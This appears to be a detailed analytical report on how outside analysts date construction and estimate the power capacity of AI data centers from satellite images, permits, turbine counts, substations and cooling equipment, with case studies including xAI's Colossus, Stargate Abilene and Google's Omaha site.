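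The later images are better evidence, because builders rarely take a frame down once it is up. If part of it is missing in a later image, it was almost certainly missing on 21 April too. The images of 28 May and 10 June, 37 and 50 days after the announcement, suggest that contractors were still laying slabs. This is weak evidence that the frame was incomplete, since a contractor can also pour a floor after the steel is standing. The image of 22 August is much stronger evidence, because it shows the foundation at the eastern end still entirely exposed four months after Khazna called the steel complete. If Khazna meant the frame of the whole building, its announcement was at least four months early.

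The Federation allows that "steel structures" in Khazna's announcement might not refer to the thin metal supports in the images. The phrase could cover only the first phase, which is mentioned later in the same sentence, and a site plan showing the phases would make that easy to check. Because Khazna describes its design as modular, the phrase could also mean steel finished at a factory but not yet erected, which satellite images couldn't confirm. Most readers would have understood the announcement to mean a standing frame, but the images can't show whether the claim was misleading or badly worded. The Federation's suggestion that Khazna timed the announcement to look ahead of schedule is therefore speculation.

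The Federation considers the new date of December 2026 much more realistic. Barakat (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, also expected in October 2025 that the site would be operational by 2026. The Federation suggests, based on these changes, that companies may be more concerned with marketing at the start of a project and give better estimates later. Ajman fits that pattern, but one site is not much evidence for it.

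### From a finished roof to a working data center

A roof is easy to date, but the data center opens later because contractors still have to fit out the halls, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this work by default. If the cooling or power equipment is not in place by then, it postpones the estimated opening date until there is evidence of both.

A site in New Jersey shows why the second condition matters. DataOne, a developer with no earlier American data centers, is building it for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025, DataOne aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, followed the work by satellite for SemiAnalysis, which sells data-center forecasts. The shell went up very quickly, but chillers for the first 25 MW reached the roof only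 in September, and contractors were still installing those for the other 25 MW on 15 December. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

Missing equipment can show that a data center will not be ready soon. On 29 October 2025, several buildings at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, had no chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that the company would miss its target of delivering 250 MW by the end of the year. Installed equipment is weaker evidence that a data center will be ready soon, because a hall with all its chillers may still have no electricity. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. Even at Shackelford, which will generate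 its own power, the first permit for the gas plant covered less than half of what the campus needs. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that Texas did not grant a larger permit until November 2026.

Published build times vary widely, mostly because they are measured between different events. For Stargate Abilene, Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) gives six months from the start of construction to the first finished shell, and 15 months to the first 200 MW in operation. Knuhtsen and colleagues measure from the land purchase, and by that measure delivery can take more than four years. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reaching 1 GW of facility power takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. Much of that range was a forecast, since Epoch AI expected five of the 13 campuses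 it covered to pass 1 GW during 2026.

SynMax has the largest published sample. Its 138 projects were all due in 2025 and made up 9 GW, or 82 percent of the capacity added in the United States that year. For each project, it measured the intervals between land clearing, the first structure and completion. It found that the median project took five months less than older planning models assume, and that large campuses were often as fast as small sites or faster. The public summary gives the five-month difference but not the median itself, so outsiders can't use it to date construction.

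### How many projects are late

The April 2026 Financial Times report on late Microsoft and OpenAI projects also cited SynMax's estimate that nearly 40 percent of American data centers due that year were at risk of delay. SynMax looks for milestones such as land clearing and foundation work in satellite images and compares them with public statements, permits and interviews, according to Tom's Hardware. It estimates completion dates using benchmarks from IIR Energy, an industry research group, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*.

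Measuring a delay also requires a deadline. In June 2026, SynMax defined delay by comparing a project's actual progress with the online date that its owner had given investors or that IIR Energy was tracking. If the April analysis used the same definition, IIR Energy supplied some of the deadlines as well as the benchmarks. SynMax calls IIR Energy its partner, so the comparison with IIR Energy's data was not an independent check.

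The press accounts don't give the number of projects behind the 40 percent figure. Which projects SynMax counted matters because many announced data centers never get far. SynMax says that nearly 600 projects once claimed they would come online in 2026, but that as of April only about 200 were likely to do so. That would mean about two-thirds miss the year, so the 40 percent must come from a shorter list or a different test.

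Knuhtsen and colleagues object to a similar claim on these grounds. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a forecast by Sightline Climate, another data firm, that as many as half of the data centers due in 2026 could face delays. Sightline had also found only about 5 GW of the American capacity due that year under construction. SemiAnalysis, using a model trained on satellite images, found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. In its view, most of the supposedly delayed capacity consists of speculative announcements that nobody should have expected to be built in 2026. Its own forecast for the sites that the big cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. This criticism would apply to SynMax's figure only if SynMax also counted speculative projects.

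Both firms have a commercial interest in the argument. SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast. SynMax sells its tracking to investors and promotes it with the claim that delays will cost companies more than $3 billion in earnings by the end of 2027. SynMax therefore has a reason to publicise delays, although it also reported in June that several projects were ahead of public expectations.

OpenAI, Oracle, SB Energy and Nebius told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule. Microsoft declined to comment, according to Wallstreetcn's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (2026). Some of these replies may be compatible with SynMax's findings. Nebius, for example, said it had delivered every batch of capacity due to Microsoft on time. DataOne originally planned to have 100 MW at the New Jersey site by the end of 2025, and only about 25 MW was running in mid-December, but Nebius's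 contract with Microsoft may have set later dates.

Outsiders can check the Shackelford case best. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the entire campus of ten buildings, which would put it far behind schedule. Wallstreetcn and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) both give that date for the first building only. SynMax saw development on one of six cleared plots in early April, while Epoch AI saw steel on three buildings on April 14. These observations don't strictly conflict, because Epoch AI's date range for the start of the other two frames includes the days between. But it seems more likely that SynMax requires more progress before it counts a building, or that its images were too coarse to show a bare frame. Building 1 was easier to see because part of its bright white roof was already on.

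The evidence of delay is weaker at OpenAI's other new Texas campus, in Milam County. SynMax and Epoch AI both saw one building under construction there in spring 2026. According to regulatory filings, that building was due by October, and Epoch AI did not expect the whole campus to be finished until late 2028, so the project could have been on schedule with only one building underway.

### Pauses and forecasts

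An analyst can infer that construction has paused when successive images show no change where progress would be expected. Epoch AI reports that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and concludes that the phase will take longer than first planned. In November 2025, it still forecast that the entire site would be operational by September 2027. This kind of inference works best while construction is still outdoors, because a building with a roof can look the same for months while electricians work inside.

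Fermi America, which raised $746 million to build a giant campus in Amarillo, Texas, itself confirmed a pause in construction. It had told investors the first million square feet would be ready by April 2026. Cleanview found that the site looked essentially the same that month as in February, with no building started, although Fermi's website described the initial phase of construction as complete. The chief executive said the company had paused because it had finished its first phase so quickly. As with Khazna's steel, the claim depends on an undefined term, and it could be true if "first phase" meant only groundwork.

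Timelines often mix observations like these with forecasts. Epoch AI's page for Shackelford lists steel observed in April 2026 and the opening of Building 10 in November 2028 in the same format, though it marks the opening as an estimate. Observations and forecasts have very different errors. The bracket for the steel on Building 2 is 86 days wide, while SynMax's forecast for the delivery of Building 1 runs from December 2026 at the earliest to the end of 2027 at the typical pace of work.

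Forecasts for the same building also depend heavily on the method. For Building 1, Epoch AI takes a completion date of 15 February 2027 from a state filing and adds six months for installation and commissioning, which gives 15 August 2027. Its default rule adds 150 days to the date the roof is finished. The roof was still unfinished on 14 April 2026, so the rule gives 11 September 2026 at the earliest, eleven months before the estimate based on the filing. Vantage has promised to hand the building over to the tenant in late 2026, but even if it does, the computers may not start until well into 2027.

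Average build times from past projects also make construction look faster than it is, because they leave out projects that stalled permanently. SynMax excludes extreme delays from its medians and says its figures apply to projects that break ground.

Build times are more convincing evidence when they rule out a completion date. According to Axios, up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction in February, and data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. A project started that month would finish between February and August 2027, so most of this capacity would almost certainly not be ready in 2026. Build times give much weaker support to SynMax's warning that 60 percent of the projects due in 2027 had not started by April 2026, because a project started that month could still finish between April and October 2027. SynMax made a better argument in its June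 report by comparing projects at the same distance from their deadlines. Half of the projects due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, but many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not done so by June 2026.

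## Counting turbines, generators and substations

The electrical equipment outside a data center gives some idea of how much power the site can use. To get megawatts, an analyst counts the machines in an image and multiplies by the rating of each machine, which almost always comes from a document.

Turbine counts alone can give a misleading estimate of power capacity, as two xAI sites show. The company's first Memphis data center, Colossus, had 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW in spring 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's press release *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The 27 turbines that xAI later brought to Southaven had a capacity of nearly 500 MW, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. An analyst who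 applied the Memphis average of 12 MW per turbine to Southaven would have estimated about 325 MW, which is about a third too low.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the Southaven turbines power Colossus 2, across the state line in Memphis. A search of the Colossus 2 campus alone would have missed them.

| Equipment | How to recognise it from above | What it can be mistaken for | Usual source of the rating |
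|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | Round exhaust stack next to a square air filter; rows facing the same way | A large backup generator | Air permit, or the data sheet for the model |
| Backup generator | Thin, pale box without fans, in a regular row along a hall | A battery cabinet or shipping container | Air permit |
| Transformer | Large box with conductors attached, inside a substation | Other equipment in the yard | Utility statement or connection agreement |
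| Switchyard | Steel frames and conductors, but no transformers | A substation | Utility documents |

Generators are the easiest of these to misidentify. The Federation of American Scientists says they have no strong visual features and identifies them by their shape and arrangement. Colossus also has large batteries and what are probably mobile containers, so a row of white boxes there may not be generators.

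### Ratings and spare machines

In the United States, the best source of ratings is usually an air permit, which a data center normally needs because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. Epoch AI finds that the permit documents give at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. The capacity matters because the 238 generators in the plans for one of Amazon's data centers for Anthropic would supply 476 MW at 2 MW each but 714 MW at 3 MW each, and both sizes are common. The plans in a permit can change, but a recent image can show how many of the generators have arrived.

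Even an accurate total only measures how much power the generators could produce, which may differ from what the data center needs. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak load, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than the peak, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that AI training can resume from saved progress after a power cut, while a cloud customer's website has to stay online. An operator needs far fewer generators to back up only the cooling, network and storage. Batteries can also supply some of the backup power. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, says in its announcement *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that Colossus has 150 MW of them.

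Spare machines cause the opposite error. Suppose a hall needs 40 MW of backup and each generator supplies 2.5 MW. Sixteen would be enough, but the operator might install 20 to cover failures and repairs. An analyst who counted all 20 would estimate 50 MW, which is 25 percent too high. Colossus probably had spare turbines too. Its turbine capacity of 422 MW was about 40 percent more than the 300 MW that xAI requested from the grid for the site, although that request may not have covered everything xAI planned to run.

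These errors can go in either direction, so it helps to have several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI found six sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, including direct reports and estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. The figures range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest is 37 percent above the lowest even though Abilene is one of the best-documented AI campuses in the world, so an estimate from a single source elsewhere deserves at least that much doubt.

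### Shared and indoor substations

A substation's transformers limit how much power it can deliver. Each is rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and the rating is slightly higher than the number of megawatts the transformer can supply to a typical load. An analyst can count the transformers in a good image but can't read their ratings, and some may be spares. If a yard has three 100 MVA transformers and the utility wants to keep the site running when one fails, the planned load is at most 200 MVA, or about 190 MW.

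An analyst can check whether a neighbouring substation serves the data center by looking for overhead lines between them in sharp images, but the connection may be underground. At Ajman, the local utility already had a power facility northwest of Khazna's site in May 2024, before there was any sign of the halls, and a housing development was under way to the east. The images can't show how much of the facility's power, if any, is for the data center, but a connection agreement could.

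The Ajman facility is also hard to recognise, because from above it is a rectangular building with a white roof. The Federation suggests that utilities in hot, dry countries such as the UAE may put substations indoors to control their temperature. The building may house transformers or gas-insulated switchgear, which has its conductors sealed in metal enclosures filled with an insulating gas. This switchgear takes up much less space than open-air equipment, so comparing the building's size with an American yard's would lead to an underestimate. Epoch AI finds that China's indoor substations still have cables coming out of them. If the cables are underground, the analyst has to rely on documents or the cooling equipment.

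### The turbines at Colossus

xAI opened Colossus in a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis in June 2024, before the grid could supply enough power, and ran it partly on gas turbines. Opponents soon began counting them from satellite images. A letter from a Memphis coalition (2024) to the Shelby County Health Department on 26 August used such a count, but the coalition could not verify the make or rating of the smaller units.

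In spring 2025 SouthWings, which provides flights for conservation work, helped the law center photograph the site from the air. The Federation reproduces one of the pictures, dated 31 March and taken from the northeast. The law center counted 35 turbines, far more than anyone outside the company had known about. Its press release gives their combined capacity but not the individual ratings, which a reader would need to check the total.

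Memphis mayor Paul Young accepted the count but said that only 15 turbines were on and that xAI was storing the others at the site, according to the e-mc2.gr news report *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*. A stored turbine looks much like a running one in an ordinary photograph, so the law center sent up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera, as Gillies recounts. The thermal images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat.

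This is strong evidence against the mayor's account. If he was right at the time of the flight, 18 of the hot turbines were off. A turbine stays warm for some time after it stops, so one or two might have been off, but machines in storage would have been cold. xAI could also have started more turbines between the mayor's conversation with the company and the flight. The thermal pictures don't show how much power each turbine was producing, so xAI may have been generating far less than 422 MW.

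The table gives the published counts alongside the permits in force at the time.

| Date | Evidence | Turbines | Air permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Aerial photograph | 35 present | None; application pending for 15 |
| April 2025 | Thermal photographs from an aeroplane | 33 hot | None; application pending for 15 |
| 1 July 2025 | Satellite image | At least 24 present | None until the next day |
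| 19 October 2025 | Satellite image | 12 visible | Permit for 15 |

The July count of 24 turbines comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, describes the image behind the count as thermal, but the law center calls it a satellite image and claims only that the turbines were still at the site, so the image isn't evidence that 24 were running.

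### Whether the turbines needed permits

The Federation makes a serious mistake about the permits when it states that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 turbines clearly violated them. Data Center Dynamics also treated 15 of the turbines as already permitted. But the health department said in August 2024 that the turbines had no air permit (Daily Memphian, *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*, 2024), and an xAI subsidiary, CTC Property, did not apply for permits until January 2025 (Hardiman, *XAI plans to use natural gas turbines long-term*, 2025). The law center's April press release describes the turbines as operating without any permit, and Wittenberg confirms that none had one before July (*Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, 2025). The Federation may have mistaken the pending application for a permit.

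xAI had no permit, so the dispute was over whether the turbines needed one. The law center argued that all 35 were illegal under the Clean Air Act, while the county held that the temporary turbines were exempt. The photograph could not settle that question, though if xAI had held a permit for 15 turbines, a picture of 35 would have been good evidence that it had 20 too many. The count still mattered to the law center's case, because the center argued that so many turbines required a "major source" permit, the kind for large polluters.

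The county relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", according to the NAACP (2025), the civil rights organisation that the law center represented. The exemption covers certain movable engines that would otherwise count as stationary sources of pollution. In a webinar quoted by Willison (2025), xAI's environmental consultant similarly said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. According to Fortune (2025), Patrick Anderson, an attorney at the law center, replied in June 2025 that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. Satellite images can show turbines in the same place a year apart, but they would be of limited help in checking the time limit because xAI could have replaced one turbine with another of the same model in between.

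On 2 July 2025 the health department approved 15 permanent turbines. According to the Tri-State Defender, it said that xAI had met all the applicable rules and that the turbines would have equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. The Memphis Flyer reported that the department considered the temporary turbines irrelevant to this permit. The law center's comparison of 24 turbines with an allowance of 15 therefore depends on counting temporary turbines toward the allowance, which was part of the dispute.

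xAI maintained that it had complied with all applicable laws. When the law center moved to appeal the permit, the company told WREG that it had already decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those the permit allowed. The Greater Memphis Chamber supported the decision and described the 15 turbines as an emergency backup. The county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one on 15 December 2025, the Tri-State Defender reported.

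A month later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed with the law center on the general question. In a passage quoted by the NAACP, the agency said it had historically regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources and not as nonroad engines. That position greatly weakens the county's argument, but it did not lead to action against xAI in Memphis. Anderson said in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that his group had hoped the health department would step in, but that it never did.

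The Federation counted 12 turbines in the image from 19 October 2025 and concluded that xAI was complying with its permit. The image supports only the claim that the number of visible turbines was within the limit. The permit covers 15 turbines of one model, the Solar SMT-130, according to *Primary documents*, a compilation that quotes it. Twelve turbines of another model, or twelve without working pollution controls, could breach the permit. To check compliance, an inspector would also need the turbines' specifications and emissions records.

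### The third substation

The Federation also used an image of Colossus to estimate the capacity of a substation. It started from a picture published in July 2024 by the Memphis utility, MLGW, which had labelled an existing substation northeast of the building as 8 MW and the site of a future one to the northwest as 150 MW. The October 2025 image shows a third substation, to the southeast, that is roughly the same size as the northwestern one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

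MLGW's figures broadly agree. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 142 MW from the new northwestern substation and 8 MW from the existing one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and MLGW was building a substation to provide it that autumn.

This agreement is weak validation because the answer was public five months before the date of the image. Anyone who had read the announcement could have subtracted the 150 MW xAI was already receiving from the planned total of 300 MW, without looking at the substation. The Federation's analyst may well have reasoned from the size alone, but readers can't tell what she would have concluded if the utility had announced 80 MW or 250 MW. The case was also favourable because the two substations serve the same customer on the same utility's network and were built close together in time, so they probably have similar designs. A match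 between them provides little evidence about substations in other states, let alone indoor ones.

The utility's figures also measure the power xAI receives, not substation capacity. xAI was receiving 142 MW through the northwestern substation, which may be able to deliver more. Since 142 and 8 add up to exactly 150, the 142 MW could be the rest of xAI's allocation. The Federation takes the difference between 142 and 150 as a sign that its method is only marginally accurate, but that difference may be unrelated to the size of the yard. The northeastern substation is a harder case for the method because it was there before xAI's new substations and may serve other customers, so its size would be a poor guide to the 8 MW that xAI draws from it.

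A better test would use several dozen substations with published ratings, built by different utilities. Analysts would estimate each one's capacity from images before looking up the rating, then publish all the errors. They could do this cheaply with old Google Earth images, because most substations change little from year to year.

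## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, as Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. If the computers in a building draw 100 MW, the cooling equipment has to remove about 100 MW of heat. An operator can leave some computers without backup generators, but all of them need cooling, so the cooling equipment is usually a better guide than the generators to how much power the building's computers can draw.

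Epoch AI has built a model on this principle to estimate the IT power a building could support with all its cooling equipment at full output.

### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of equipment, because a chiller and a cooling tower of the same size remove very different amounts of heat. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's footprint. In an image with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, one of the 5.5-metre fans at Google's Omaha site is about 18 pixels wide, so misjudging its diameter by one pixel changes its calculated area by about 11 percent.

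A regression then converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Epoch AI fitted its regressions to the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For air-cooled chillers it uses the number of fans, and it has a separate model for cooling towers. A research group in Karlsruhe developed a similar method for city buildings and published its coefficients. Barth, Menberg and colleagues, in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, use these formulas:

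capacity of an air-cooled chiller = 53.3 kW × number of fans

capacity of a cooling tower with fans on top = 130.5 kW × footprint in square metres

The first formula is based on 527 products and the second on 634. The first gives an estimated capacity of about 1.3 MW for each 24-fan chiller at Stargate Abilene.

Epoch AI then calculates the power of the building in two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

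facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power, which makes the overhead more than 1 but less than the peak PUE. Epoch AI's methodology doesn't give a value, but one can be estimated from SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, which attributes 60 to 80 percent of a data center's non-IT electricity to cooling and the rest to electrical losses, lighting and other uses. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power uses 40 MW for everything else. Losses, lighting and other uses would account for 8 to 16 MW of that, so the overhead would be about 1.08 to 1.16. This is approximate because the shares describe electricity use over time, not at the peak, and some transformers release their heat outdoors.

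Suppose a building has 100 of the 24-fan chillers. Their combined capacity by the Karlsruhe formula is 128 MW. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 116 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 163 MW. If one of the large cloud companies ran the same building, the default peak PUE of 1.2 would give a facility power of 140 MW. The choice of default doesn't affect the estimate of IT power, because IT power is calculated before PUE is applied.

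Epoch AI bases the defaults partly on published averages. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW, while SemiAnalysis has used 1.35 for a typical data center that rents out space. Peak PUE should be higher than average PUE, so a default of 1.4 assumes that new AI sites are more efficient than the ones Uptime surveyed. That is plausible, but air-cooled sites tend to have a higher peak PUE than those that evaporate water. PUE is also a poor way to compare the efficiency of different server types. Operators usually count the fans inside servers as IT load, according to SemiAnalysis, so switching to liquid-cooled servers with fewer fans can raise the PUE while lowering the total power.

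### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

For the Google building in Omaha with seven two-fan cooling towers, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which Epoch AI converts to megawatts using the industry's nominal figures. A "tower ton" is a unit of heat rejection equal to 4,396 watts, and it corresponds to a flow of 3 gallons per minute:

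144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, which is good evidence that the model can estimate the nominal capacity of a large tower from its fans. It doesn't show how much heat the towers actually remove, since that also depends on how much the water cools as it passes through. The conversion assumes a drop of 10 °F (about 5.6 °C), and the same flow would carry half as much heat if the drop were half as large.

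The nominal figure also includes heat that doesn't come from the halls. A tower ton is 25 percent larger than a chiller ton, to allow for the heat that the chillers' compressors add to the water. Barth and colleagues assume only 3.51 kilowatts of cooling for the same flow of 3 gallons per minute, which would put the Omaha building at 169 MW. That figure is better if Google uses chillers between the halls and the towers, but the higher one applies if the towers cool the water from the halls directly.

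Neither figure is close to the IT power that Epoch AI assigns to the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the cooling model among its methods but gives each of the three completed buildings 79 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, each building's facility power would be 95 MW, so its cooling capacity should be between 79 and 95 MW. Without adjustments, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Subtracting the compressor heat and treating one of the seven towers as a spare still leaves 145 MW.

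Epoch AI doesn't explain the gap on its Omaha page. Google may have installed several spare towers or sized them for hotter computers it plans to add later. The 79 MW figure may also be too low. The permit doesn't show which explanation is right because it gives the towers' capacity, not the building's load. Omaha is therefore a successful test of the regression, but it doesn't support the later steps that convert cooling capacity into IT power.

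### How accurate the estimates are

According to Epoch AI, a machine's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the operating point its designers choose. TechSpot reports that fan speed is one reason for this range. A chiller whose fans run slowly, perhaps to limit noise, moves less air and so removes less heat than an identical-looking one with its fans at full speed.

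Epoch AI has not found errors this large in the cases it could check. The table lists its results alongside those of Barth and colleagues, who tested their formulas on installed machines.

| Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Two known cooling capacities | Near-perfect agreement |
| Epoch AI | Other reference values, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips | 77 to 118 percent of the reference value |
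| Barth and colleagues, chillers | 36 machines on a research campus in Germany | Total 7.7 percent too high; average deviation 18.5 percent |
| Barth and colleagues, towers | 596 towers in Manhattan | Total 23 percent too high; average deviation 48 percent |

The Epoch AI results are not independent tests, because Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. The largest error was greater before this tuning. A model usually fits the cases used to tune it better than new ones. If the reference data included the Omaha permit, even that agreement is partly due to the tuning.

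Epoch AI seems to allow for this in its overall accuracy estimate. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. All the reference cases were within a factor of 1.3, so it expects to do worse on new sites. For an estimate of 100 MW, a factor of 1.4 means a true value between 71 and 140 MW. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution, half of the estimates would be within a factor of 1.2 and 95 percent within a factor of 1.7. These margins are too wide to tell a 100 MW building from a 130 MW one, though Epoch AI described them as surprisingly narrow when it launched its hub in 2025.

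The Karlsruhe tests are more informative in one respect, because the formulas were fitted to product catalogues rather than to the machines tested. For Manhattan, Barth and colleagues used New York State's register of cooling towers, which lists nominal capacities. The estimates were much less accurate for towers than for chillers. They were generally too high for towers above 16 MW, and the same error could affect estimates for data centers, where a tower can have nearly twice that capacity. But Epoch AI's tower model also uses fan diameter, so it may not have the same bias.

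Most of the uncertainty comes from converting size into capacity, so a sharper image won't remove it. The group's software counted fans and measured tower footprints with a total error of less than 1 percent, though it used pictures much sharper than a satellite's.

Adding up many sites won't necessarily remove the error either. Random errors tend to cancel in a total, and on that basis Barth and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of 51 percent for the cooling capacity of a typical Manhattan building but only about 2 percent for the whole borough. Yet before they adjusted the formula, the total for 596 towers was 23 percent too high. Errors shared by every estimate don't cancel, so an estimate of total AI data-center power could be badly off even if it covers hundreds of sites. Barth and colleagues used the deviations to correct their formulas before applying them to the rest of Manhattan,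 so the corrected formulas haven't been independently tested.

To test its model independently, Epoch AI would have to stop adjusting it and apply it to sites not used to tune it, recording each estimate before anyone looked up the true value. Permits and equipment registers could supply the true cooling capacities, but checking IT power would also require figures from operators, ideally metered peak demand for a building known to be full. The sites should include several companies' designs and both hot and cool climates. Having different analysts measure the same images would also help, because they may disagree about a machine's type as well as its size.

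### When the equipment misleads

Misidentifying the type of machine has caused the largest known error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI saw large fans and applied its cooling-tower model, which gave a power estimate of 1.5 GW. This estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, and Epoch AI later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers.

Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes a sealed loop in which water circulates past 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. These fans are larger than the ones on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, so the usual rule that large fans indicate a cooling tower does not hold here. Distinguishing the two matters because a cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, while a dry cooler only warms air. Evaporating one kilogram of water takes as much heat as warming about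 240 kilograms of air by 10 °C.

Water records could have revealed the mistake. Barth and colleagues assume that a cooling tower needs fresh water equal to 2 percent of the flow through it. At the nominal flow rate used for Omaha, towers rejecting 1.5 GW would need nearly 30 million gallons a day at full load. A utility would have had to plan for a customer that large, so the lack of such a plan would be strong evidence against towers.

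Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts current IT power at 369 MW and doesn't list the cooling model among its methods. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 GW of facility power for the whole campus by late 2027 and called the figure more speculative than its other estimates. The more recent projection is 2.26 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at the default peak PUE. Changes in Microsoft's plans may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* does use the cooling model for the sister site near Atlanta, where drone images are available.

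Some buildings, such as Amazon's standard halls, have no obvious cooling equipment to measure. Epoch AI's current model doesn't cover these halls, but Epoch expects the design to become less practical as AI servers use more power in less space. For now, an analyst has to rely on other evidence for these buildings, such as generator permits. Barth and colleagues list other ways an analyst can miss cooling equipment, which always makes the estimate too low. Machines may stand under a roof or on the side of a building, and a site that draws cold water from a lake may need no outdoor machines at all.

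Counting spare cooling units makes the power estimate too high, as counting spare generators does. Data centers commonly install at least one spare chiller, and Barth and colleagues found no way to tell from an image which machines are backups. One spare for a row of 20 chillers adds only 5 percent to the estimate, but a second complete cooling system would double it, which is outside the factor of 1.4.

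Climate affects how much heat cooling equipment can remove. A dry cooler loses heat in proportion to how much hotter its coils are than the air. Coils at 50 °C are 20 degrees hotter than the air on a 30 °C day but only 10 degrees hotter on a 40 °C day, so the same airflow removes about half as much heat unless the operator lets the coils get hotter. A chiller can raise the temperature of its coils by running its compressors harder, which takes more electricity. A cooling tower's capacity also depends on humidity, because water evaporates more slowly into damp air.

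A row of air-cooled chillers in the United Arab Emirates will support fewer computers than the same row in Wisconsin. A model that uses one nominal capacity everywhere will tend to overestimate the power of sites in hot countries. Some liquid-cooled chips tolerate warmer water, which is easier to cool with outside air, so the same cooling equipment can support more computers.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

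Stargate Abilene shows how Epoch AI combines a cooling estimate with other evidence. Its six estimates of facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value instead of averaging the six, which puts its figure well below the range's midpoint of about 165 MW.

The facility figure can be reconstructed from the IT power. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed 421 MW of IT power for the first four buildings, or about 105 MW each. Multiplying that by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 147 MW, so the figure appears to depend on a standard ratio rather than a measurement of the site's overheads. With a ratio of 1.3, each building would need 137 MW, which is below all six estimates.

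By November, Epoch AI had revised the IT power to 103 MW per building. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk had told investors in September that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which matched a figure reported earlier by Crusoe, the campus's developer. The revised figure also makes the highest of the six estimates, 190 MW of facility power per building, look doubtful, because it would imply a peak PUE of 1.84, far worse than the industry average. The 190 MW probably includes spare capacity or uses a different definition of power. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that companies have reported the capacities of Stargate sites inconsistently.

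The six estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI took both a power capacity and a number of chips from Crusoe's 2024 impact report, so a direct estimate and a chip-based one can share a source. If Crusoe built the campus for more chips than Oracle installed, both estimates would be too high. Oracle's statement adds some confidence because a company may face legal trouble for misleading its investors. But Oracle and Crusoe are partners on the project and may be quoting the same design figure.

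The cooling-based estimate differs in starting from the equipment on the site. It still isn't fully independent if Abilene was one of the reference cases used to tune the model, which is quite possible given how much is known about the campus. It would be cleanest to compare the company's figure with the untuned model's estimate.

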